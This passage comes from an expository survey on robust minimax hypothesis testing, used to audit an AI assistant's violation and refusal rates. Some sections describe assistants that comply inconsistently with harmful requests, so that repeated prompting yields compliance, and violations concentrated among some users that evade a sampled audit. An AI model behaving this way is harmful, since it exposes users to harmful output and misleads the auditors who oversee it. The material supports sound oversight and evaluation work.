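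$$q_0 = \max\{c_0\, p_1,\ (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0\}, \qquad q_1 = \max\{c_1\, p_0,\ (1-\varepsilon)\,p_1\},$$

where the maximum applies to each category separately, and the constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ make the probabilities sum to 1. On the acceptable side, all the contamination goes to the categories that look most like misbehaviour. On the unacceptable side, it goes to the categories that look most innocent.

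With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, fine conversations and refusals keep 99% of their nominal probability under $q_0$, which comes to 0.98901. Violations get the remaining 0.01099, so $c_0 = 0.01099/0.03 = 0.366$. Under $q_1$, refusals and violations keep 99% of theirs, or 0.099, and fine conversations get 0.901, so $c_1 = 0.901/0.95 = 0.948$. The pair is

$$q_0 = (0.9405,\ 0.0485,\ 0.0110), \qquad q_1 = (0.9010,\ 0.0693,\ 0.0297).$$

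Wherever $p_1/p_0$ is larger than $(1-\varepsilon)/c_0$, the formula gives $q_0 = c_0 p_1$ and $q_1 = (1-\varepsilon)p_1$, so their ratio is the constant $(1-\varepsilon)/c_0$. The same thing happens at the lower end, where the constant is $c_1/(1-\varepsilon)$. In between, the factors $1-\varepsilon$ cancel and the ratio is the nominal one. The result is a *clipped likelihood ratio*:

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0} = \min\left\{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{c_0},\ \max\left\{\frac{c_1}{1-\varepsilon},\ \frac{p_1}{p_0}\right\}\right\}.$$

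Here the clipping limits are 0.958 and 2.70. A violation now multiplies the evidence by 2.7 instead of 30, while a refusal still multiplies it by 1.43. If the nominal acceptable assistant never committed violations, the unclipped factor for a violation would be infinite, and the clipped one would be 2.97.

Knowing the distributions only approximately reduces the information each conversation provides. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(q_1\|q_0) = \sum q_1 \ln(q_1/q_0)$ is the average amount that one conversation adds to the logarithm of the ratio when $q_1$ is the true distribution. The table shows how quickly this divergence falls.

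| Contamination ε | Factor for a fine conversation | Factor for a refusal | Factor for a violation | Information per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 1.43 | 30 | 0.078 |
| 0.1% | 0.948 | 1.43 | 15 | 0.058 |
| 0.5% | 0.953 | 1.43 | 5.0 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 0.958 | 1.43 | 2.7 | 0.016 |
| 2% | 0.969 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.006 |
| 4% | 0.991 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.0004 |

At 1% contamination, the information is a fifth of its nominal value. The loss is smaller for a certifying test, which depends on the evidence for acceptability when the assistant is acceptable. That evidence, $D(q_0\|q_1)$, falls from 0.030 to 0.012. To keep both error probabilities at 5%, the auditor needs about 120 conversations if the nominal distributions are exactly right, and about 400 if 1% of the data may come from any distribution.

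The unclipped test needs fewer conversations when the assumed distributions are exactly right, but it can fail badly when they are not. If the true distribution is $q_0$, which is in the acceptable neighbourhood, the logarithm of the unclipped ratio rises by an average of 0.004 per conversation. If an auditor raises the alarm whenever that ratio is above 1, the probability of a false alarm rises from about 61% with 1,000 conversations to about 85% with 10,000. With the clipped ratio and 1,000 conversations, both error probabilities are below 1% throughout both neighbourhoods.

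### Where the hypotheses merge

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the neighbourhoods eventually share a distribution, and then no test can separate them. A shared distribution must give each category at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the larger of its two nominal probabilities. The larger probabilities sum to 1 plus the total variation distance $d$ between $p_0$ and $p_1$, so this is possible once $(1-\varepsilon)(1+d) \le 1$, or

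$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

For the assistant, $d = 0.05$ and the neighbourhoods meet at $\varepsilon = 4.8\%$. The distribution they share at that point has 90.5% fine conversations, 6.7% refusals and 2.9% violations.

Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, compare the merging point to the breakdown point of an estimator, which is the share of bad data beyond which the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. A statistician can look for an estimator with a higher breakdown point, but the merging point depends only on the hypotheses, so a better test cannot change it. In one of their examples, with two bell curves, the hypotheses merge at about 28% contamination. The audit limits used earlier, 0.1% and 0.3% violations with refusals at 5%, are 0.002 apart in total variation distance and merge at 0.2% contamination. If more than two log entries in a thousand might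 be arbitrary, the certificate based on 5,000 conversations provides no guarantee, even with a larger sample.

Contamination can remove the advantage of the most informative category well before it makes the hypotheses indistinguishable. In the table, a violation counts for no more than a refusal once $\varepsilon$ reaches 2%. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give an example where two common categories have nearly the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and a rare third category occurs under only one of them. If the contamination is just large enough to hide or fake the rare category, the test has to rely on the common ones and needs far more data. They prove that a change in $\varepsilon$ that is small even relative to $\varepsilon$ can raise the required sample size from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

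An auditor who guesses $\varepsilon$ too high may therefore collect a much larger sample than necessary, but guessing too low is worse. Vallinayagam and colleagues also construct cases in which a test designed for slightly too little contamination fails completely, with its two worst-case error probabilities summing to nearly 1 however large the sample. The auditor should therefore base $\varepsilon$ on separate evidence, such as a second check of a few hundred log entries, and lean towards the high side.

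### One pair for every sample size

The formula for $q_0$ and $q_1$ contains neither the level nor the sample size. Huber justified this with a condition on a single observation, now called *stochastic dominance*. For every threshold $\lambda$, every $P_0$ in the null and every $P_1$ in the alternative,

$$Q_0\!\left[\frac{q_1}{q_0} > \lambda\right] \ge P_0\!\left[\frac{q_1}{q_0} > \lambda\right], \qquad Q_1\!\left[\frac{q_1}{q_0} \le \lambda\right] \ge P_1\!\left[\frac{q_1}{q_0} \le \lambda\right].$$

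In words, no acceptable distribution produces misleadingly high ratios more often than $Q_0$, and no unacceptable one produces misleadingly low ratios more often than $Q_1$. The same pair must satisfy this condition at every threshold.

For the assistant, the ratio takes three values, so only two events need checking: a violation, and a violation or refusal. The largest probabilities of these events in the acceptable neighbourhood are 1.1% and 5.95%, and $q_0$ reaches both. The smallest in the unacceptable neighbourhood are 2.97% and 9.9%, and $q_1$ reaches both.

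Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found out which sets behave this well. Let $v(A)$ be the largest probability that any distribution in a set gives to the event $A$. Their theorem covers a set if two things are true of these ceilings. The set has to contain every distribution that respects all of them, and they have to satisfy

$$v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \ \le\ v(A) + v(B).$$

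A function $v$ with this property is a *2-alternating capacity*. In practice, when one event contains another, a single distribution in the set gives both events the highest probabilities the set allows, as $q_0$ did for "violation" and "violation or refusal". For contamination, $v(A) = (1-\varepsilon)p_0(A) + \varepsilon$ for every non-empty event, and the inequality is easy to check.

If both hypotheses have this form, a least-favourable pair exists that satisfies stochastic dominance, and the minimax test is an ordinary Neyman–Pearson test between the two members of the pair. Huber and Strassen call this condition "in a certain sense also necessary", and Bednarski (1982) later proved a related converse.

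Huber and Strassen showed that such a pair also minimises a family of distances between the hypotheses at once, including KL divergence. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (Fauß and Zoubir, 2016) gives a criterion for recognising such a pair that is often easier to apply. The pair must maximise $\sum \min\{q_0, \lambda q_1\}$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$, where the sum is the smallest weighted total of the two error probabilities that a test of one observation can have.

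### When independence is already the worst case

Stochastic dominance also has a consequence for data that are not i.i.d. Write $s(x) = \ln\big(q_1(x)/q_0(x)\big)$ for the evidence from one conversation and $S_n$ for the total from $n$ of them. The auditor raises the alarm if $S_n > t$. Suppose the assistant is acceptable but its conversations influence each other, and that the distribution of each conversation, given all the earlier ones, is always in the acceptable set. Whatever the first $n-1$ conversations were, dominance gives

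$$P\big(s(X_n) > t - S_{n-1} \,\big|\, X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}\big) \ \le\ Q_0\big(s(X) > t - S_{n-1}\big).$$

Replacing the last conversation with an independent draw from $Q_0$ therefore cannot make a false alarm less likely. The same step works for the conversation before it, and so on back to the first. At the end, all $n$ conversations are independent draws from $Q_0$, and the chance of a false alarm is at least as high as it was at the start. The same argument with $Q_1$ covers misses. The i.i.d. case is therefore the worst one, although, as Fauß and colleagues stress, nobody has to assume that the data are i.i.d.

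This applies to the earlier certificate, which is issued when 5,000 conversations contain eight or fewer violations. Even if the assistant's violation rate drifts or depends on earlier conversations, the chance of a false certificate is still at most 3.7%, provided that the probability of a violation in each conversation, given the earlier ones, is never below 0.3%.

That proviso is much stronger than a requirement on the average rate. Suppose the auditor scores 20 conversations from each of 250 users, and the assistant commits violations in every conversation with 0.3% of users and in none with the others. The average rate is 0.3%, but once a user has had one harmless conversation, the violation rate in that user's other conversations is zero. The auditor certifies the assistant whenever the sample contains no affected user, which happens 47% of the time. An auditor can enlarge the sets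 until they include such conditional distributions, but Fauß and colleagues warn that with strong dependence the sets soon become too large to be useful.

The refusal limits lack this protection. Rates are unacceptable if they are at most 2% or at least 10%, and no set with such a gap can meet Huber and Strassen's condition. Suppose the auditor scores 400 conversations as they arrive, and the assistant follows a fixed schedule, refusing 2% of requests in 250 of them and 10% in the other 150. Each conversation comes from an unacceptable distribution, yet the expected number of refusals is 20, the same as for an acceptable assistant. The rule that certifies at 14 to 29 refusals would pass this assistant about 92% of the time.

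The result can also fail for tests with a stopping rule. According to *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018), if a test continues until the evidence crosses either an upper or a lower threshold, the least-favourable distributions generally depend on the data so far. They shift the evidence towards whichever threshold does more damage from its current position.

A more powerful opponent would see the entire sample before choosing which observations to corrupt. For two nominal distributions, Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a test against this opponent needs, up to constant factors, no larger a sample than a test under ordinary contamination with a slightly higher $\varepsilon$.

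### Ways to write down "acceptable"

Huber designed contamination neighbourhoods for faulty data, and they are an odd way to define good behaviour. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the acceptable neighbourhood contains an assistant with a violation rate of 1.1%, eleven times the nominal rate. Accepting that assistant makes sense if the extra violations are errors in the log, but few auditors would want to pass it if they are real. Fauß and Zoubir find the contamination model too pessimistic because it allows the outliers to be anything, and too optimistic because it requires the rest of the data to follow the nominal distribution exactly.

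Huber's other kind of neighbourhood contains every distribution within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one. Probability can move from any category to any other, so this neighbourhood contains the contamination neighbourhood with the same $\varepsilon$. With a radius of 1%, the least-favourable pair for the assistant is (0.94, 0.049, 0.011) and (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The likelihood ratio for a violation is then only 1.8, and the information per conversation is 0.007, less than half of what remains under 1% contamination. The two neighbourhoods meet when the radius reaches 2.5%, half the distance between the nominal distributions.

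A *density band* is the set of all distributions whose probability for each category lies between a floor and a ceiling set by the auditor. It needs no nominal distribution. Kassam extended Huber's result to bands in 1981, in *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities*. The acceptable set from the start of the audit, with violations at 0.1% or less and refusals between 4% and 6%, is a band, and so is the set of distributions with at least 0.3% violations. In a least-favourable pair for these two sets, the violation rates are 0.1% and 0.3%, and the ratio between the other two categories is the same in both distributions. The refusal rate in the acceptable distribution can be anything from 4% to 6%, so the pair is not unique, but every choice gives the same likelihood ratio.

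Bands also let the auditor limit the effect of contamination. Suppose 1% of the log may be faulty, but a second check shows that faults can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the violation rate of an acceptable assistant. In the worst case, the rest of the contamination then falls on refusals. A violation counts for 7.4 instead of 2.7, and a refusal for 1.25 instead of 1.43. The information per conversation rises from 0.016 to 0.036, a larger gain than the auditor would get from doubling the sample.

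A *divergence ball* contains every distribution whose divergence from the nominal one is at most a fixed radius. It suits cases where all the data deviate a little from the model, rather than a few observations deviating a lot. Fauß and colleagues note that estimating a single radius from data is usually easier than estimating a floor and a ceiling everywhere. However, it is harder to see what the radius permits. The table compares three neighbourhoods of the nominal acceptable assistant, sized to allow the same violation rate.

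| Acceptable set | What the auditor specifies | Highest violation rate | Highest refusal rate | One pair for every sample size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, 1% | nominal distribution and fraction | 1.1% | 5.9% | yes |
| Total variation, 1% | nominal distribution and radius | 1.1% | 5.9% | yes |
| KL ball, radius 0.0164 | nominal distribution and radius | 1.1% | 9.3% | no |
| Band from the audit limits | floor and ceiling per category | 0.1% | 6% | yes |

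The KL ball lets refusals almost double, because a given divergence permits larger absolute changes in a common category than in a rare one. If the nominal assistant never produces a category of behaviour, such as violations, no KL ball around it contains an assistant that does. A band is the most transparent choice for an auditor who can state limits for each category, and it keeps Huber and Strassen's guarantee.

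### Why Kullback–Leibler balls have no such pair

The three categories are enough to show why a KL ball fails. Within the ball in the table, the distribution with the most violations has 1.1% violations and 4.9% refusals. The distribution with the most violations and refusals combined has 9.4% in total, but only 0.19% violations. To satisfy stochastic dominance at every threshold, $Q_0$ would have to reach both maxima, and no distribution in the ball does. If two of the categories had the same ratio, one of the events would no longer matter, but there would still be no least-favourable pair, because the worst distributions on the two sides would then have different ratios in those categories.

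Other divergences have the same problem. For example, *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* (2014) notes that balls in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, have no Huber–Strassen pairs.

A minimax test for one observation can still exist. Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, derived one for KL balls around two nominal distributions that mirror each other. Huber's test limits the likelihood ratio where the evidence is strongest, whereas Levy's sets it to 1 where the evidence is weak, because small errors in the model could have produced that evidence. But the least-favourable distributions depend on the threshold, so the guarantee may not hold when the auditor multiplies the ratios over 5,000 conversations. Fauß and colleagues describe a workaround that builds a band with the same least-favourable pair for a single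 observation. The test then has a strict guarantee for the band, but the band generally contains different distributions from the ball.

Another option is to give up the guarantee at each sample size and study the speed at which the worst error probabilities shrink as the sample grows. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, connects this asymptotic problem to Huber's. The asymptotic test comes from solving

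$$\min_{0<u<1}\ \max_{g_0,\, g_1}\ \sum_x g_1(x)^u\, g_0(x)^{1-u},$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ range over the two hypotheses. The sum measures how much the distributions overlap. Gül proves that if a minimax test exists for every finite sample size, its least-favourable pair also solves this problem. When the maximising pair is unique, solving the asymptotic problem is therefore enough to find the finite-sample test. Huber had to guess the form of his pairs and then verify them, whereas Gül derives them step by step.

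The derivation also covers total variation neighbourhoods with different radii, which Huber's formulas did not. An auditor who has studied many acceptable assistants and few unacceptable ones could use a radius of 0.5% for the acceptable ones and 1% for the unacceptable ones. A violation would then count for 3.3 instead of 1.8. With equal radii, the two clips multiply to 1 if the nominal distributions mirror each other. Gül states that they always do, but for the assistant with radii of 1%, Gül's own equations give clips of 0.968 and 1.82, whose product is 1.76.

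For KL balls, the result changes little in practice, because the asymptotic test exists but no corresponding finite-sample test does. The asymptotic test gives the auditor only a rate at which errors eventually shrink, while a certificate based on 5,000 conversations requires a bound on the error at that sample size.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Fauß and colleagues accept part of the common criticism that minimax tests are too pessimistic because they use data to guard against distributions that may never occur. If the auditor can reliably estimate the unknown features of the distribution, a test that adapts to the estimate will usually do better. They recommend worst-case design when no good estimator exists, when conditions change too quickly for one to keep up, or when the entire shape of the distribution is uncertain. They also argue that least-favourable distributions are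 plausible, since the most damaging contamination in a test looks like ordinary data from the other hypothesis, which a slightly faulty sensor could produce. Likewise, $q_0$ describes an acceptable assistant whose log wrongly records one conversation in a hundred as a violation.

By this reasoning, an audit with three categories is a mixed case. A few thousand conversations are enough to estimate the category rates well, which favours adapting. But the auditor cannot learn from any amount of scored data which recorded violations are genuine, and so has to tolerate that uncertainty.

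Saha and Ramdas's *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) states the objection most precisely. The null hypothesis is a total variation neighbourhood of a nominal distribution, and the alternative is everything outside it. The test estimates the true distribution $S$ as the data arrive, and in the long run its evidence grows at the rate $\min_R D(S\|R)$, where $R$ ranges over the null. No valid test can accumulate evidence faster, even if its designer knows $S$. The method builds on robust e-values, such as those in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024), whose error guarantee holds however often the auditor looks at the data.

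The adaptive test's advantage depends on how bad the assistant is. With neighbourhoods of radius 1% and an assistant that follows $p_1$, the evidence from the minimax ratio grows by 0.0137 per conversation, nearly twice its guaranteed 0.0074, and the adaptive test reaches 0.0159 in the long run. For a much worse assistant, with 85% fine conversations, 5% refusals and 10% violations, the rates are 0.050 for the minimax ratio and 0.136 for the adaptive test. The minimax test is slow here because it gives each violation a factor of only 1.8, however many occur.

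However, the adaptive test loses some evidence while it learns. Saha and Ramdas show that, for three categories and $n$ conversations, the average loss is at most $\ln\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$, or about 8.5 after 100 conversations. With the much worse assistant, the adaptive test is guaranteed to be ahead of the minimax test on average only after about 100 conversations. A minimax test at the 5% level raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20, which takes about 60 conversations. If the assistant follows $p_1$, the adaptive test needs nearly 8,000 conversations before the bound guarantees that it has caught up. It may catch up much sooner, but for samples of a few hundred conversations, the objection that the minimax test is too pessimistic is weak. The adaptive test also cannot certify that an assistant is acceptable, because it can only raise alarms.

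The objection is strongest when the sets are too large. Fauß and colleagues call a test "over robustified" when the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for nearly all the data, or when the verdict often depends on drawing lots. The 4% row of the contamination table shows the first sign, since no factor is further from 1 than 1.09. An auditor in that position should check whether all the distributions in the sets are plausible. If they are, the data cannot support a verdict, and using a less cautious test would only hide that.

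## From the 1980s to the 2010s: How much data it takes to tell two sets of distributions apart

Even an auditor with sensible sets may have too little data to decide between them. A theorem that Charles Kraft published in 1955, and credited to Lucien Le Cam, gives the smallest total error any test can achieve when telling two sets of distributions apart. In the following decades, statisticians and computer scientists worked out how much data it takes to reduce this error.

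### The smallest possible sum of errors

Let $\mathcal{P}_n$ contain, for every acceptable behaviour, the distribution of a whole sample of $n$ observations, and let $\mathcal{Q}_n$ contain the same for every unacceptable behaviour. The *convex hull* of a set, written co, contains all mixtures of its members. To draw from a mixture, pick one member at random with fixed weights and take the entire sample from it. Every test has a worst-case chance of a false alarm and a worst-case chance of a miss. The smallest possible sum of the two is

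$$R_n = 1 - d\big(\mathrm{co}(\mathcal{P}_n),\ \mathrm{co}(\mathcal{Q}_n)\big),$$

where $d$ is the smallest total variation distance between a mixture from one side and a mixture from the other. A sum of 1 is no better than ignoring the data.

Mixtures matter here, as in Lehmann and Stein's recipe, because a test's chance of raising an alarm under a mixture is an average of its chances under the mixture's members. Any test that separates the two sets must therefore also separate their mixtures, and if two such mixtures are at distance $d$, the test's error sum is at least $1-d$.

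The converse has a geometric proof. If there are finitely many possible samples, each distribution is a point in space, and a test's chance of an alarm is a linear function of that point. When two convex sets are apart, a flat boundary fits between them and defines a test. Kraft used this argument. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) uses a minimax theorem instead, as Wald did for his game against nature.

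The theorem's one condition is a *common dominating measure*, which means that every distribution in both sets must have a density with respect to the same reference measure. Categorical scores and texts always satisfy it, because counting measure can serve as the reference, but scores on a continuous scale may not. Larsson and colleagues give an example in which each distribution in the null always produces one fixed number between 0 and 1, unknown to the statistician, while the alternative draws numbers uniformly from that range. The distance between the hulls is 1, which would imply a perfect test if the theorem applied, yet a single number gives no evidence. With two numbers from the same source, the statistician can tell the null from the alternative by checking whether they are equal. They also prove that the equation holds without any condition once the hulls include certain limits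 of their members.

They also solve a case that could arise in an audit. Suppose a scorer rates the severity of each conversation from 0 to 1, and the mean severity is at most 0.1 for an acceptable assistant and at least 0.3 for an unacceptable one. For a single conversation, the best test raises the alarm with a probability equal to the score. Its worst-case error sum is 0.1 for false alarms plus 0.7 for misses, or 0.8. The least-favourable pair produces only the scores 0 and 1, so in the worst case a graded score gives the auditor no more information than a yes-or-no score.

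### A prompt that needs several answers

Some requests fall on the border of a provider's policy. Suppose the provider would accept an assistant that always complies with such a request or one that always refuses it, but not one that decides by coin flip, because users could then repeat the request until the assistant complied.

If the auditor asks only once, no test can detect the coin flipper. An equal mixture of the two consistent assistants complies half the time, as the coin flipper does, so the hulls touch and the error sum is 1. Asking about more prompts doesn't help. For 1,000 borderline prompts there are $2^{1000}$ consistent assistants, one for each pattern of complying and refusing. Picking one at random and asking it each prompt once produces the same distribution of answers as flipping a coin for every prompt.

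Repeating the same prompt does help. A consistent assistant gives $n$ identical answers, while the coin flipper does so with probability $2 \times 2^{-n}$. An auditor who raises the alarm whenever the answers differ never raises a false one, and misses the coin flipper with probability $2^{1-n}$. This is also the smallest error sum that the theorem allows, because the closest mixture overlaps with the coin flipper only on the two unanimous sequences:

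$$R_n = 2^{1-n}.$$

The sum is 1 for one answer, 0.5 for two and about 0.03 for six.

Real assistants are rarely perfectly consistent, so the provider might also accept one that departs from its usual answer 2% of the time. With six answers, the unanimity rule would then raise a false alarm 11% of the time. A rule that uses ten answers and allows one to differ would raise a false alarm 1.6% of the time and miss the coin flipper 2.1% of the time.

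Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this kind of inconsistency occurs in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Some of this variation came from changing the temperature, but labels still differed across the five runs at the highest temperature for 13% to 24% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, where a model should give the same response each time, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels, partly because the judge was inconsistent. One request for harmful instructions received three refusals, nine partially compliant responses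 and eight fully compliant ones.

For one of the models, a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and ten when the auditor pools several temperatures. These sample sizes suit an auditor who wants to know what a model usually does, but they are too small to show whether it is consistent, since a model that chooses between two answers with equal probability will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time.

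### Why guaranteed power needs an indifference zone

In the coin-flip example the two sets are well apart and only their mixtures touch, so a larger $n$ solves the problem. If the sets themselves touch, no sample size does. Take an acceptable and an unacceptable distribution at distance $\delta$ for a single conversation. Swapping the conversations from one distribution to the other, one at a time, shows that independent samples of $n$ conversations are at most $n\delta$ apart. For any test with level $\alpha$,

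$$\text{guaranteed power} \ \le\ \alpha + n\delta.$$

When the sets touch, some pairs have arbitrarily small $\delta$, so the guaranteed power cannot exceed $\alpha$. Cen and Alur's formulation has this problem because it leaves no gap between compliance and non-compliance. Violation rates of 0.1% and 0.1001% differ by 0.000001, so with 5,000 conversations the power at 0.1001% is at most half a percentage point above $\alpha$. With a larger sample, the same problem arises for a closer pair of rates.

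A narrow indifference zone is possible but requires many conversations. The table lists approximately how many are needed to keep both error probabilities at 5% when violation rates up to 0.1% are acceptable.

| Unacceptable from | Width of the zone (percentage points) | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 16,000 |
| 0.11% | 0.01 | 1.1 million |
| 0.101% | 0.001 | 110 million |

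Once the zone is narrow, making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as much data. An auditor who is uneasy about letting a 0.2% assistant through can calculate how much more data a stricter test would need.

### Ingster's question

In a series of papers in 1993, Yuri Ingster asked how small a difference between distributions a given amount of data can reveal. The null hypothesis is one known distribution, and the alternative contains every distribution at least $\rho$ away from it. *Adaptive minimax testing in inverse Gaussian sequence space models* (2020) describes a finite-sample version, the *radius of testing*, which is the smallest $\rho$ for which some level-$\alpha$ test has a probability below $\beta$ of missing any given distribution in the alternative. When $\rho$ is well above this radius, a test can detect every distribution in the alternative. *Minimax nonparametric testing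 in a problem related to the Radon transform* (2011) explains, for a related setting, that no test keeps the total error small when $\rho$ is well below the radius.

For violations alone, the amount of data needed comes from the same calculation as the table. With 5,000 conversations, the unacceptable set can start at a violation rate of 0.30%, and with 20,000, at 0.19%. The problem is harder when there are many categories and the auditor doesn't know which have changed.

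Suppose the reference distribution gives each of $k$ categories probability $1/k$. We can build a hard alternative by grouping the categories in pairs and giving one category in each pair probability $(1+2\varepsilon)/k$ and the other $(1-2\varepsilon)/k$. The auditor doesn't know which is which. Every such distribution is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the reference, but their average over all the ways of choosing the larger category in each pair is the reference itself. A single observation is therefore uninformative, as in the coin-flip example.

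The evidence comes from matches, which are pairs of observations in the same category. A pair matches with probability $1/k$ under the reference and $(1+4\varepsilon^2)/k$ under the alternative. A sample of $n$ contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the auditor expects about $n^2/(2k)$ matches under the reference, with random variation of about $n/\sqrt{2k}$. The alternative adds about $2\varepsilon^2 n^2/k$ matches. This excess is large enough to distinguish from the random variation once $n$ is of the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$, which can be far smaller than $k$.

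### The price of tolerance

Equality with one known distribution is a stricter standard than most audits need. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study a *tolerant* test. It must accept every distribution within $\varepsilon_1$ of the reference and reject every distribution at least $\varepsilon_2$ away, and it promises nothing in between. Write $r$ for $\varepsilon_1$ divided by the square of $\varepsilon_2$. Up to constants and one factor of $\log k$, the required sample size is

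$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\,\max\{r,\ r^2\}.$$

With $\varepsilon_1 = 0$, only the first term remains. When $\varepsilon_1$ is a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon_2$, such as a half, the second term dominates. Earlier work by Gregory and Paul Valiant and others had settled how the sample size grows with $k$ in that case. The table compares the two cases for a million categories and a distance of 0.1. It omits constants and uses natural logarithms.

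| What the test must accept | What it must reject | Order of the sample size | For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference only | Distance ε or more | √k/ε² | 100,000 |
| Distance up to ε/2 | Distance ε or more | k/(ε² log k) | 7.2 million |

Auditing against an acceptable set is closer to the case in the second row, because the set contains many distributions. An auditor who allows refusal rates from 4% to 6%, for example, does not need the assistant to match a reference exactly. The first row suits narrower questions, such as whether a provider has secretly replaced one model with another.

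Tolerating small deviations from the reference requires much more data, because repeats no longer separate good behaviour from bad. With a million equally likely categories, shifting a probability of 0.001 into a single one moves the distribution only 0.001 from the reference but doubles the chance that two observations match. An alternative at distance 0.1 that spreads its deviations evenly, as in the construction above, raises that chance by only 4%. A test that counted repeats would therefore flag the harmless change and overlook the serious one.

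Canonne and colleagues rescale each category's contribution so that a few heavy categories cannot dominate. In this example, their test tolerates deviations up to about 0.001 with a sample of the same order as the equality test's. The auditor doesn't need to know $\varepsilon_1$ in advance, and the test achieves nearly the best tolerance the sample allows. To accept deviations of 0.05, however, the auditor essentially has to estimate the distance from the reference, which takes a sample nearly as large as the number of categories.

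When the acceptable set is not simply everything close to one reference, *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) suggests splitting the sample. The auditor uses the first half to choose a candidate from the acceptable set, and the second half to run a tolerant test of whether the true distribution is close to that candidate. The tolerance has to cover the error in choosing the candidate. It is an open question how large the set can be before this strategy stops working well.

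### From whole answers to a few scores

The obvious categories for a language model are its possible outputs. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and users often request 250 at a time, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing*. There are about $10^{1277}$ possible answers of this length. Even for two-token answers, the formulas imply that an equality test at distance 0.1 needs about 13 million samples and a tolerant test needs about 70 billion.

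These formulas assume a worst-case reference distribution, but a real model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Canonne and colleagues also derive a version of their result that depends on the particular reference, roughly replacing $k$ with the number of outcomes that have appreciable probability. For open-ended text, this number still grows quickly with length because each token usually has several plausible continuations.

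Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try to exploit the structure of text in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. They compare a model's output with a reference distribution from a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a probability to each string. They exclude strings beyond a certain length, where the reference has little probability, and run a tolerant test on the rest. The sample size still grows exponentially with the cut-off length, and they have not tried the method on a real model. Their theorem also states that the test accepts every distribution closer than $\varepsilon$ and rejects every one further away. No test can do this with a fixed sample, because the two sets touch. The tolerant test inside their algorithm separates distances of $\varepsilon/3$ and $\varepsilon$, so an auditor would have to allow an indifference zone at least that wide.

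More control over the sampling can remove the dependence on $k$. According to *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025), if a tester can sample from the distribution restricted to any chosen set of outcomes, the sample size needed for an equality test depends only on $\varepsilon$. An auditor has a limited form of this access when they can fix the opening words of an answer, but not when they work from a log of past conversations.

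The usual solution is to compare fewer things. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) counts two distributions as different only if some yes-or-no function from a limited class, such as small decision trees, gives noticeably different results on them. Scoring outputs into a few categories takes this further, because the auditor compares only the category rates, and the number of samples needed no longer depends on the length of the answers. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) proves that with $s$ categories and a failure probability of $\delta$, a tolerant test needs on the order of $(s + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the two thresholds on a scale that counts distances double.

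Even this bound can be far too high for a particular audit. For the limits of 0.1% and 0.3% on violations, it gives nearly 400,000 conversations, ignoring constants, but 5,000 are enough. The bound is higher because it also has to cover references whose categories are all common, and counts of common categories vary much more than counts of rare violations.

Scoring also discards information. Merging categories never increases the distance between two distributions, and Larsson and colleagues prove that the same holds for two hypotheses. They also show that a finite set of categories can come as close as desired to the best possible error sum. But to find such a set, the auditor has to know which distinctions matter.

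Suppose two assistants both have the behaviour distribution (0.949, 0.050, 0.001), but weapons instructions make up a tenth of the first assistant's violations and all of the second's. Both assistants produce the three scores at the same rates, so no number of scored conversations can separate them. If the auditor gives weapons instructions their own category, its rate is 0.01% for the first assistant and 0.1% for the second. An auditor who raises an alarm at three or more such cases in 5,000 conversations has a 1.4% chance of a false alarm on the first assistant and a 12% chance of missing the second.

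What the auditor scores also matters. An auditor who asks every prompt six times but records only the overall refusal rate loses the evidence against the coin flipper. Labelling each group of six answers as unanimous or mixed preserves that evidence.

A certificate therefore covers only the scores behind it. The certificate for violations and refusals gives no assurance about the accuracy of the assistant's medical advice, or about a behaviour whose trigger never appears in the sampled prompts. To extend it, the auditor has to add categories, set limits for them, and usually collect more data.

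### When both distributions are unknown

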